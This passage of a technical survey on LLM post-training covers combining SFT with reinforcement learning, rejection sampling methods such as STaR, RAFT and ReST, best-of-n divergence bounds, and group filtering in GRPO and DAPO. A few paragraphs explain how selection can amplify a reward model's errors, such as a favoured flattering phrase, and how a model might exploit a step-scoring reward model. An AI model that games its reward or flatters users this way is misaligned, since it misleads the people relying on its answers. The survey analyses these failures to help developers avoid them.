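*Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) tested five mixed methods (LUFFY, HPT, SRFT, CHORD and MIFO) with only 128 demonstrations. It ran them all in one codebase, which removes some of the differences between papers. HPT did better when it applied only SFT to those 128 examples than when it also used reinforcement learning on them. This shows that combining two signals on the same problems can be worse than using one, but it does not test the full two-stage pipeline.

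A better SFT method may also achieve what mixed training was meant to. *RASFT* (2026) keeps the supervised loss but uses the model's rollouts to weight each demonstration, giving more weight to those for problems the model fails. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B it averaged 23.47%, above both LUFFY and GRPO. That experiment used one small model, so it is weak evidence about larger ones.

Results for vision-language models are less favourable to any combination of SFT and reinforcement learning. In *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, SFT on long reasoning improved answers to difficult questions but made the models wordier and worse on simple ones, while reinforcement learning encouraged generalisation and shorter answers. Running the two in sequence, interleaving them, and moving gradually from one to the other all failed to combine their benefits, according to Niu, Bai and colleagues, whose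 own argument follows.

Developers can also return to SFT when reinforcement learning stops working, as *Limite 1B* (2026) did with a one-billion-parameter model. Its first reinforcement run made an average of 19 updates on each set of rollouts. The second made nine and limited the size of the gradients more tightly, but it improved the model only a little and eventually became unstable. The developers judged that more SFT would then be a more efficient use of compute, so they did that, averaged the weights of several models, and started a third reinforcement run. This approach alternates whole stages rather than mixing both signals in every update.

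### The claim that the two stages cannot be separated

A theoretical argument seems to favour mixed training. Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) claim to prove in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* that whichever stage comes second damages what the first achieved. They conclude that developers should optimise SFT and reinforcement learning jointly.

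Both theorems assume that the two stages draw their prompts from the same distribution and that the reward is bounded. The theorem about SFT followed by reinforcement learning also assumes that the SFT model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ reproduces the distribution of the demonstrations exactly. Reinforcement learning then uses a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ towards this model and reaches the exact optimum. Under these conditions, the SFT loss rises by

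$$C_1(\beta)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{SFT}}}\!\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{SFT}}}\!\left[r(x,y)\right]\right]\ge 0.$$

The mathematics is correct, but the result is less surprising than it sounds. $C_1$ equals the average KL divergence from the SFT model to the reinforced model, and a model that fits the demonstrations perfectly can only fit them worse after any change, whether from reinforcement learning or something else.

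A higher SFT loss also does not necessarily mean a worse model. For the prompt that asks for an explanation of photosynthesis in exactly three sentences, suppose half the demonstrations have three sentences and half have four. The reward is 1 for three sentences and 0 for four, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After reinforcement learning, the optimal model writes four sentences about once in 22,000 attempts, and its SFT loss has risen by 4.3. The loss rises because the model no longer imitates the demonstrations that broke the instruction, which is what the developer wanted.

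If every demonstration earns the full reward, $C_1$ is zero, and reinforcement learning could not improve an SFT model that reproduced the demonstrations exactly. Real models do not fit their data exactly, so reinforcement learning can still improve them, but in that case the theorem's main assumption does not hold.

The theorem about the reverse order starts from a model that reinforcement learning has brought to a local maximum of the expected reward $J$. SFT then changes the model by an average KL divergence of at least $a$, but not so much that it leaves the region around the maximum. In that region, Niu and colleagues take the reward to fall by at least $\lambda$ for each unit of divergence, and so obtain

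$$J(\pi_{\text{after SFT}})\le J(\pi_{\text{RL}})-a\lambda.$$

The argument depends almost entirely on this condition, which often fails because many different responses can earn the full reward. If SFT makes the model prefer one correct three-sentence explanation to another, the divergence is positive but the reward stays the same, so no positive $\lambda$ satisfies the condition. A KL penalty causes a further problem because it keeps the model near its reference even when moving further away would increase the reward. The trained model is therefore normally not at a maximum of the reward alone, and later SFT could in principle raise that reward.

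Niu and colleagues also prove a weaker result without the condition on $\lambda$, which limits how much SFT can raise the expected reward but does not rule out an increase. If SFT changes the model by an average divergence of at most $B$ and rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the expected reward can rise by at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{2B}$.

The experiment used Qwen3-0.6B and CoLA, a set of 10,657 sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The reward was +1 for the right label and −1 for the wrong one. When GRPO followed two epochs of SFT, the SFT loss rose immediately and ended above that of the original model. When SFT followed GRPO, the reward dropped sharply. The original model labelled about 69.5% of sentences correctly, and the final model labelled 67.2%.

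The second result is odd, because the SFT data contained the correct labels and should have raised accuracy. The SFT stage may have been poorly tuned, since the model ended up worse than it started. Niu and colleagues allowed for differences in answer format when they scored it, but a result from one small model on one classification task is weak evidence for a general law. The first result is only about the loss, which can rise while the answers improve, as in the photosynthesis example.

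Neither the theorems nor the experiment includes mixed training, so they do not show that it would avoid these losses. A model trained on a combined objective has to make the same compromise whenever the objective's two parts conflict. It can't fit the demonstrations better than the best SFT model or earn more reward than the best reinforced model. If training alternated between short phases, the theorems' logic implies that each phase could undo some of the previous one. The Zurich team's experiments bear more directly on the practical question of which procedure reaches the best compromise for a given amount of compute.

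### Which SFT checkpoint to pass to reinforcement learning

A developer using the two-stage pipeline has to decide when to stop SFT. The checkpoint with the highest score is not always the best one to start reinforcement learning from. Jin and colleagues found that PPO worked only when it started from a checkpoint in the middle of their SFT run.

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a 30-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning started from checkpoints after 1, 8 and 16 epochs of SFT. Training collapsed from the 1-epoch and 16-epoch checkpoints, even though the 16-epoch model was more accurate on a single attempt than the 8-epoch one. From the 1-epoch checkpoint, reinforcement learning amplified mistakes that the reward for correct answers did not catch. With the 16-epoch checkpoint, the probabilities computed by the rollout software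 and the training software differed about five times as much as with the 8-epoch one. A large mismatch makes the update unreliable because the update depends on these probabilities.

Single-attempt accuracy also doesn't show how varied a model's answers are. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have 50% accuracy. With eight rollouts per problem, every group from the first model is a zero-signal group, but over 99% of the second model's groups contain both successes and failures. Researchers therefore also measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

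*PriFT* (2026) compared ordinary SFT with DFT, a version that reweights the loss during training, and then applied the same reinforcement learning method to each model. The DFT model was better before reinforcement learning but gained less from it, especially on pass@16. The paper suggests that reweighting had concentrated the model's probability on a narrower set of solutions. The paper's own method, also called PriFT, gave the strongest final results overall.

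A model that scores lower after supervised training can still score higher after reinforcement learning. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) trained agents on records of actions and the observations that followed them. One 8-billion-parameter model learned to predict only the actions, and another learned to predict both. The second scored lower after SFT, but after GRPO it was 3.4 points ahead on pass@16. It still scored lower with one or two attempts, so the better checkpoint depended on how many attempts the user could make.

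The opposite result is also common. In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the models that best balanced new and old skills after SFT generally stayed ahead after reinforcement learning. Weaker models often improved more, particularly on tasks outside the training data, but usually did not catch up. A low SFT score is therefore no advantage in itself. Since the Zurich team got most of the benefit in 50 steps, a developer with several candidate checkpoints could give each a short reinforcement run and continue with the best, though this would miss a collapse that happens later.

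### Keeping old abilities

The dispute is about training on demonstrations of the task that the reward measures, not about replaying data for other skills. Faulty SFT baselines on mathematics benchmarks are not evidence for or against replay, and the Zurich team did not measure instruction-following.

If anything, this result makes replay more relevant, because the pipeline that did best in mathematics starts with SFT on long reasoning traces, which can badly weaken instruction-following. A developer who applies this pipeline to a finished assistant can add replay data to both the SFT and reinforcement learning stages, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

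One comparison suggests that the order of training also affects abilities the model already had. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) ran SFT and reinforcement learning in parallel, computing both updates from the same parameters at every step. Parallel training preserved abilities outside mathematics about as well as reinforcement learning alone, while every recipe based on SFT lost 5 to 8 percentage points. Parallel training also did well when the model had many attempts at a mathematics problem, but on a single attempt it was less accurate than either SFT or reinforcement learning alone.

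## Rejection sampling: training only on samples that a reward model accepts

Rejection sampling trains the model on its own high-scoring responses instead of on outside demonstrations. How closely this matches a policy gradient update depends on how the developer selects and reuses those responses.

### The algorithm

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample $n$ responses to each from the current model.
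2. Score every response with a reward model or verifier.
3. Keep the best response to each prompt, or every response above a threshold.
4. Train the model on the kept responses with the SFT loss, then return to step 1 with the updated model.

According to Lambert, successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, but developers have published few other details. Lin and colleagues, whose weight-averaging experiments are described above, sampled 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, trained on the best response to each, and repeated the process with the updated model. They found this far more sample-efficient than always sampling from the starting checkpoint.

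The selection rule affects which prompts the model learns from. In Lambert's example, which has five prompts and four responses to each, keeping the best response per prompt yields one example for every prompt. Keeping the five highest-scoring responses overall yields two examples for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best response scored 0.6. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so their scores may not be comparable across prompts. Lambert also suggests a control run that trains on randomly chosen responses. If it does as well as the main run, selecting by reward did not help.

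The name comes from statistics, where rejection sampling means accepting each draw with a probability that makes the accepted draws follow a chosen distribution exactly. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) applies this to the KL-penalised objective introduced earlier. Accepting a response with probability $\exp((r-r_{\max})/\beta)$ produces samples from the optimal policy for that objective. But if $\beta$ is 0.1, a response scoring half a point below the maximum has only a 0.7% chance of acceptance, so developers usually keep a fixed share of the responses instead. This amounts to optimising a reshaped reward. With a verifier that returns 0 or 1, keeping every correct response is also rejection sampling in the statistical sense, because the kept responses follow the model's own distribution over correct responses.

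### STaR, RAFT and ReST

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, taught GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, to write out its reasoning. They had the model attempt every training question, kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on it. They then repeated the process with the new model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the final model scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times larger that had learned to give answers directly.

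STaR generated one response per question, always choosing the most probable next token. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) instead sampled several responses, kept the one that a reward model ranked highest, and continued training the current model on it. ReST (2023) generated a large set of responses and trained on it several times, raising the reward threshold each time. Meta also used rejection sampling for *Llama 2* (2023). *WHALE* (2026) applies it to agents, training only on the tokens the model generated and not on tool results.

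### Why filtering is a policy gradient

Let $C$ be the set of correct responses to a prompt $x$, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives one of them. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$,

$$\nabla_\theta\, p=\sum_{y\in C}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is REINFORCE without a baseline. A developer can estimate it by sampling $n$ responses, adding up the SFT gradients of the correct ones and dividing by $n$. One SFT step on fresh, accepted responses therefore moves the model, on average, in the direction that raises the expected reward.

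Dividing by the number of accepted responses instead of $n$ changes the objective. The average gradient over correct responses is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\mid y\in C\right]=\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p}=\nabla_\theta\log p,$$

the gradient of the log success rate. It gives a prompt with a 1% success rate 100 times the weight it has under expected reward. With a limited number of samples, however, the model often has no correct response to learn from. If the program skips such prompts, the expected update is

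$$\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p,$$

so the weight can never exceed $n$. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derive equivalent results. The table shows the weight on $\nabla p$ under each objective. The GRPO column assumes a large group.

| Success rate $p$ | Expected reward | Averaging over accepted responses, $n=8$ | Log success rate | GRPO |
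|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 7.7 | 100 | 10.1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 4.2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

How a developer assembles the training set therefore affects the objective. Pooling all correct responses weights each prompt by its number of correct responses, which approximates the gradient of expected reward. Keeping one random correct response per prompt has the same expected effect as averaging over that prompt's correct responses, so it gives hard prompts more weight than pooling does.

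It is unclear whether the extra weight is desirable. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues that the log success rate is the principled objective, since it is the log-likelihood of the correct answer when the reasoning is treated as a hidden variable. The paper reports that its method, which also subtracts a baseline, needed up to 20 times fewer samples than GRPO at test time with a perfect verifier. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the log success rate to the plain success rate. All these objectives are highest when every answer is correct, so for a sufficiently flexible model the choice affects only the path of training. But real models have limited capacity and training stops early, so the choice could still matter.

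The match with the policy gradient also depends on how the developer trains:

- **Stale samples.** The derivation requires responses from the current model. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* calls rejection sampling fine-tuning, they all come from the original SFT model, so training imitates that model's correct answers even after the policy has changed.
- **Several passes.** Only the first gradient step uses fully fresh samples, and further passes can also make the model memorise particular wordings. *WHALE* takes several steps on each set of accepted responses but updates the sampling model before generating the next set.
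- **Graded rewards.** With a threshold of 0.7, the filter treats a score of 0.69 the same as a score of 0. Training then raises the chance of passing the threshold, which may not be the same as raising the average reward.

With a graded reward, one can instead keep every response and weight its loss by $\exp(r/\beta)$. In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested this on existing responses and found that it did worse than ordinary SFT. With $\beta=5$ and most rewards between −2.5 and 2.5, most weights were between about 0.6 and 1.6. The model therefore still learned a good deal from poor responses, and the result is only weak evidence about stronger weighting.

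### How far choosing the best of n moves the model

If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, the probability that eight samples contain at least one correct answer is $1-0.8^8$, or 83%. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, the probability is 8%, and reaching 83% would take about 178 samples.

The distribution of the best of $n$ responses differs from the model's original distribution. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that

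$$\text{KL}\big(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\le\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

where $\pi^{(n)}$ is the distribution of the best response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model that generated the samples. For $n=8$ the limit is about 1.2 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms, and for $n=32$ it is 2.5. Earlier papers had treated this formula as exact, but the true divergence can be much smaller. If a model has only two possible responses, both equally likely, it never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is.

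The limit also assumes that the rule always returns a response. Suppose the model succeeds 20% of the time and the developer drops the prompt whenever all eight samples fail. Every kept response is then correct, and the divergence is $\log 5$, or 1.6 nats, which exceeds the limit for the best of eight.

Each round of rejection sampling multiplies the effective number of samples. If the model learns the best-of-eight distribution exactly, the best of eight samples from the new model is equivalent to the best of 64 from the original. A third round is equivalent to the best of 512, for which the KL divergence from the original model is at most 5.2 nats. The gains shrink as $n$ grows. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of $n$ beats a single sample at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 89% for eight and 97% for 32.

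Beirami and colleagues take a small divergence as a sign that the model largely keeps its abilities. But the divergence that best predicted forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments is measured in the other direction, from the starting model to the trained one. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives its limit as $n-1-\log n$, which is 4.9 nats for eight samples and 27.5 for 32. This limit is much larger because choosing the best response makes low-scoring responses extremely rare. SFT may learn this distribution only partly, but a divergence of 1.2 nats in the first direction is not enough to show that the model keeps its old abilities.

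### Learning from problems the model fails

If no response to a problem passes the filter, that problem yields no training example. Zelikman and colleagues found that STaR therefore eventually stopped solving new problems. They addressed this by giving the model the correct answer as a hint, asking it to write reasoning that led to it, and then training on that reasoning with the hint removed. In their arithmetic experiments, this sped up learning, especially at the start.

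The hint can also make it easier for a model to give a correct answer after bad reasoning. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports that in preliminary tests, models given the answer often reasoned wrongly and then stated it anyway. A developer who uses hints therefore needs to check the reasoning too. Demonstrations and partly solved problems, described earlier, are alternatives to hints.

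If the model sometimes solves a problem, discarding its wrong answers loses less information than it might seem to. Probabilities add up to 1, so making correct responses more likely makes the others less likely overall. When the samples come from the current model, a baseline that gives wrong answers a negative weight only reduces noise in the gradient estimate, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* found that it helped most with few samples. Wrong answers can also help train a separate verifier. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes V-STaR, which trains its verifier on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

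### Easy prompts and the allocation of samples

With eight samples per prompt, a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time yields about seven accepted responses on average, while one that it solves 10% of the time yields fewer than one. If the developer pools these responses, most of the training data comes from prompts that the model already solves reliably. Keeping at most one response per prompt reduces this imbalance, but many hard prompts still contribute nothing. Davis and Recht describe sampling each prompt until it has a fixed number of correct responses, which gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the log success rate. This could take thousands of samples for a very hard prompt, and it would never finish for a prompt that the model cannot solve.

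Yao and colleagues instead divide a fixed number of samples among prompts so as to reduce the noise in the average gradient. Let $p_i$ be the acceptance rate for prompt $i$, $n_i$ its number of samples, and $G_i$ the typical size of the gradient from its correct responses. The variance of the update is at most

$$\sum_i\frac{G_i^2}{p_i\,n_i},$$

and for a fixed total this is smallest when $n_i$ is proportional to $G_i/\sqrt{p_i}$.

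Suppose two prompts have equal gradient sizes and acceptance rates of 64% and 4%, and we have 40 samples to divide between them. The rule gives eight samples to the easier prompt and 32 to the harder one. The expected numbers of accepted responses are 5.1 and 1.3, compared with 12.8 and 0.8 under an equal split. The bound on the variance is about a quarter lower than under an equal split.

Used alone, this formula would spend most of the samples on nearly impossible prompts, including some with a wrong reference answer. Yao and colleagues therefore replace $\sqrt{p_i}$ with

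$$\sqrt{p_i+\frac{\alpha}{p_i^{\,b-1}}},$$

where $\alpha>0$ and $b\ge 2$ are settings the developer chooses. As the acceptance rate approaches zero, the number of samples now does too. The method first has to estimate $p_i$ and $G_i$ from a smaller set of samples, which can make a hard but solvable prompt appear impossible.

Yao and colleagues tested GVM on mathematics with RAFT++, a version of RAFT that adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average over five benchmarks rose by just over three points from 36.4%, though nearly half of that gain came from one small set of competition problems. The 7-billion-parameter model's average rose only from 49.06% to 49.13%. They also report that the smaller model learned two to four times as fast. That figure counts training updates but not the samples used for the estimates, so it can overstate the speedup. The results suggest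 that better allocation mainly speeds up training and raises the final score only for some models.

### Correct answers from bad reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer also accepts lucky guesses. Suppose 10% of a model's responses contain sound reasoning and reach the right answer 95% of the time. The other 90% are unsound but reach the right answer by chance 20% of the time, as on a five-option question. Then only 35% of the accepted responses contain sound reasoning. If the question instead requires a numerical answer, and unsound responses get it right 1% of the time, that share rises to 91%. Using questions with free-form answers is therefore a simple way to improve the filter.

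Even the weaker filter raises the share of sound reasoning from 10% to 35%, and a second round would raise it to 71% if the other rates stayed the same. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves that, similarly, rewarding correct answers in GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely on average, as long as correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does.

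The theorem depends on that gap persisting. Training can also reinforce unsound shortcuts that happen to work on the training questions, and as these become more reliable, the filter favours sound reasoning less. Hints make this worse because they let almost any reasoning end in the right answer. A reward model that scores each step could reject some of these responses, though the language model might learn to exploit the reward model's errors instead.

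### Loss of variety and errors in the reward model

A ranking filter can eliminate a style even if the reward model scores the alternative only slightly higher. Suppose half of a model's responses are plain and half are chatty, and the reward model always scores the chatty ones 0.01 higher. If the filter keeps the best of eight samples, it keeps a plain one only when all eight are plain, which happens 0.4% of the time. Dong and colleagues consider ranking's insensitivity to the scale of the reward an advantage, but it also means that a trivial difference has the same effect as an important one.

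An accurate 0/1 verifier reduces variety less because it treats all correct responses equally. Variety can still shrink by chance. If one in ten correct solutions uses a particular method and the developer keeps one solution per prompt, that method will be missing for about 90% of prompts after the first round. Keeping several solutions per prompt reduces this risk, as does sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random.

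Larger values of $n$ also make errors in the reward model more harmful. Suppose 1% of responses contain a flattering phrase that the reward model wrongly scores above everything else. The best of eight contains it 8% of the time, the best of 32 contains it 28% of the time, and the best of 256 contains it 92% of the time. Repeating the selection and training has the same effect. After three rounds of choosing the best of eight, a model that learned each distribution exactly would use the phrase in 99% of its responses.

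The reward model's own scores would rise throughout. *Llama 2*, for example, shows that the gap between the best and the median reward grows with the number of samples. This gap measures the potential gain in reward, but not how much of that gain reflects better responses. To measure that, a developer needs human ratings or tests that were not used in the filtering.

Hu and colleagues selected existing responses that their reward model scored above average and trained an SFT model further on them. Human raters preferred the resulting model to the original SFT model, but GPT-4 scored it lower, at 6.05 against 6.45. The raters had assessed richness, clarity and friendliness and ignored truthfulness, so filtering may have improved the qualities that the reward model measured at the expense of others. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two judges used different criteria and the experiment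 did not vary $n$.

Dong and colleagues propose subtracting a KL penalty from each reward before ranking the responses. The penalty is $\beta$ times the rise in the response's log-probability since training began. Suppose one response scores 0.9 but its log-probability has risen by 3, while another scores 0.8 and its log-probability has not changed. With $\beta=0.1$, their adjusted scores are 0.6 and 0.8, so the filter keeps the second. The penalty makes training less likely to amplify an unusual habit round after round. It is zero in the first round, when the current and initial models are the same.

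They also point out that the accepted responses form an ordinary dataset, which people can read before training on it. In the example above, a reader would probably notice a flattering phrase that appeared in 8% of the responses before the next round made it more common. Subtler errors, such as confident false claims, would be easier to miss.

### When filtering preserves instruction-following

Filtering can weaken instruction-following even when every sample comes from the current model. For example, the earlier prompt asks for the solution to an equation in under 100 words. Suppose 40% of the model's responses meet this limit, and short responses are correct 30% of the time and long ones 60%. A filter that checks only the solution accepts 48% of all responses, and only a quarter of those are under 100 words. Training on them lowers compliance from 40% to 25%, and a second round would lower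 it to 14%.

If the filter also counts words, every accepted response obeys the limit. The acceptance rate falls to 12%, so the chance that eight samples include an acceptable response drops from more than 99% to 64%, though the developer can compensate by drawing more samples. If a reward model ranks the responses, the program should first discard any that break a constraint. Otherwise, a richer response that breaks the constraint could be chosen, as in the photosynthesis example.

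The main protection for instructions that never appear in the training prompts is that the samples resemble what the model already writes. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes rejection sampling as a way to avoid demonstrations that suit the model poorly. The experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, are evidence for this protection only when the developer keeps regenerating the samples during training.

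Training on fresh samples can still cause forgetting when the filter changes the model's behaviour a great deal. Lin and colleagues sampled anew in every round and still found enough forgetting of other skills to need weight averaging. They kept the best of 32 responses, which selects much more strongly than keeping any correct answer to a problem the model often solves. A developer can limit the change by using a smaller $n$ and fewer rounds, and can add replay examples directly to the accepted responses, since both use the same loss.

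## Filtering samples inside a policy gradient update

Rejection sampling discards every wrong answer, while GRPO uses wrong answers only from groups that also contain a correct one, because a group whose answers all get the same reward adds nothing to the reward part of the update. Some methods make this filtering explicit by dropping whole groups of rollouts and applying a policy gradient to all rollouts in the remaining groups, right or wrong.

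In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) investigated whether such filtering explains why GRPO works. They compared GRPO with methods that use more or fewer of the wrong answers.

### RAFT++ and Reinforce-Rej

Their simplest method was RAFT with a verifier as the filter, so the model trains only on its own correct responses. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio $\rho_t$ and its clip, to allow for several steps on each batch. Every correct response has a weight of 1, so PPO's objective simplifies to the average of

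$$\min(\rho_t,\ 1+\varepsilon)$$

over the tokens of correct responses.

Reinforce-Rej builds on REINFORCE, with a reward of +1 for a correct response, −1 for a wrong one, and no baseline. It uses the same ratio and clip but drops every prompt whose responses are all correct or all wrong. The table shows the weight each method gives to the responses in a group of four and the method's average score in mathematics.

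| Method | One correct, three wrong | All wrong | All correct | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | +1; 0 each | 0 | +1 each | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | +1; 0 each | 0 | +1 each | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | +1; −1 each | −1 each | +1 each | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | +1.73; −0.58 each | 0 | 0 | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | +1; −1 each | Dropped | Dropped | 56.4 | 28.5 |

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on problems from Numina-Math, a set of about 860,000 that ranges from Chinese school exercises to olympiad questions. In each iteration the model wrote four responses to each of 1,024 prompts. Scores are averages over three benchmarks (Math500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench), with 16 responses per problem. Before training, the Qwen model scored 23.6 and the Llama model scored 13.1.

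RAFT++ trained only on correct answers and came within 0.2 points of GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama. It needed clipping to get this close, since a version with the ratio alone did worse than plain RAFT. Reinforce-Rej matched GRPO, and its 0.1-point lead is too small to be meaningful. Xiong and colleagues consider its main advantage to be "KL efficiency", meaning that it reaches a similar reward while staying closer to the starting model. This could help limit forgetting, because Shenfeld and colleagues found a link between divergence and lost skills, but Xiong and colleagues tested only mathematics.

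### Which groups did the damage

To find out why GRPO beat REINFORCE, Xiong and colleagues changed one part of REINFORCE at a time on the Llama model. Dropping groups in which every answer was wrong raised the training reward most. Dropping all-correct groups alone helped little, though dropping both kinds gave a slightly better reward and steadier entropy. Also dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. They concluded that GRPO's advantage comes mainly from dropping prompts the model always fails, rather than from normalising the rewards.

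They suggest that all-wrong groups produce noisy and misleading gradients. The noise is real, but on average the direction is right. For a prompt with success rate $p$ and groups of $n$ responses, all-wrong groups add an average of

$$(1-p)^{n-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,p$$

per response to the REINFORCE gradient, and this raises the success rate. The trouble is that any one group only makes four particular wrong answers less likely. The freed probability can go to other wrong answers or to garbled text, and several steps on the same batch can amplify the error.

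The result for another variant doesn't fit the conclusion. This variant subtracted the group's mean reward, which sets every weight in a zero-signal group to zero, so it ignored the same groups as Reinforce-Rej. Yet Xiong and colleagues report that it increased the KL divergence and did not improve the reward, so ignoring those groups can't be the whole explanation. The ablation does give good evidence that all-wrong groups harm REINFORCE when wrong answers score −1 and there is no baseline. With rewards of 1 and 0, all-wrong groups would already have had no weight.

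### What wrong answers contribute

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed at around iteration 100 and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues link the slowdown to entropy, which fell much faster in both models under RAFT++, making them less likely to find better solutions.

Suppose a toy model with one adjustable score per response answers a problem wrongly 50% of the time and uses each of two correct methods, B and C, 25% of the time. A training step that reinforces B raises its probability to 52% but lowers C's to 19%. A step of the same size against the wrong answer lowers that answer's probability to 32% and raises B's and C's to 34% each. Reinforcing B gives a slightly higher success rate, 70% against 68%, but makes C less likely even though C is also correct.

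Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training only on correct responses improved single-attempt accuracy but lowered the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. Training only on wrong responses improved both, with up to 256 attempts, and often matched or beat PPO and GRPO.

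Raising the upper clipping limit from the usual 0.2 to 0.28, a change known as "clip-higher", can also keep entropy up without using wrong answers. At 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops the increase, while one at 0.9 can approach 1. The higher limit gives unlikely tokens more room to rise. On Llama, it stabilised the entropy of RAFT++ and improved its later progress, so part of the weakness of training on correct answers alone can be fixed.

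Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, are more critical of methods without negative feedback. They trained small instruction-tuned models on 1,800 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, using LoRA and eight responses per prompt. Their method, RGRA, keeps GRPO's group-relative advantage and KL penalty but removes the probability ratio and clip. The table gives average scores on five English mathematics benchmarks.

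| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 32.8 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 |
| RGRA | 26.5 | 38.3 |
| GRPO, positive advantages only | 17.0 | 35.7 |
| RAFT | 8.7 | 36.0 |
| REINFORCE on raw rewards | 22.6 | 30.9 |

The smallest model collapsed within 20 steps under both RAFT and positive-only GRPO, and its responses shrank to almost nothing. On the larger model, RAFT achieved about 70% of GRPO's gain, so Carrino and colleagues' conclusion that negative feedback is indispensable is too strong for that model. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, all five methods finished between 19.0 and 20.2.

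The reward, which gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format, may also have contributed to the collapse. Carrino and colleagues describe RAFT as keeping the highest-ranked response to each prompt, so if all eight responses were wrong, the model would imitate a well-formatted wrong answer. This would happen often with a weak model. Xiong and colleagues' version kept only correct answers. The two REINFORCE baselines also differ, since raw rewards of 0 to 1.1 never penalize a response.

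RGRA's formula assumes that responses come from the current model, so the probability ratio between the current model and the one that generated the responses is 1, and there is nothing to clip. A developer who takes several steps on each batch still has reason to keep clipping, because the ratio can move away from 1 after the first step. This difference may explain why the studies also seem to disagree about clipping.

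A model probably learns more from some wrong answers than from others. A verifier gives the same reward to a solution with one error in the last line as to an incoherent one, and Xiong and colleagues suspect this is too coarse. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning and uses them as negative samples. It also cites earlier evidence that near misses give a much stronger learning signal than random errors.

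### DAPO's dynamic sampling

Reinforce-Rej leaves a smaller batch whenever it drops a group. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, fills the gap with new prompts. For each batch of prompts, the program does the following:

1. It samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and checks the answers.
2. It keeps a group only if the number of correct responses is above 0 and below $G$.
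3. It draws more prompts and repeats these steps until it has enough groups for a full batch.
4. It computes GRPO's advantages and updates the model.

The number of extra prompts depends on how often the model succeeds. If each response to a prompt is correct with probability $p$, the chance of a zero-signal group is

$$z=p^G+(1-p)^G,$$

and filling the batch takes $1/(1-z)$ times as many prompts. The table gives the figures for groups of eight.

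| Success rate | Chance of a zero-signal group | Prompts needed per usable group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 13 |
| 5% | 66% | 3.0 |
| 20% | 17% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 1.0 |
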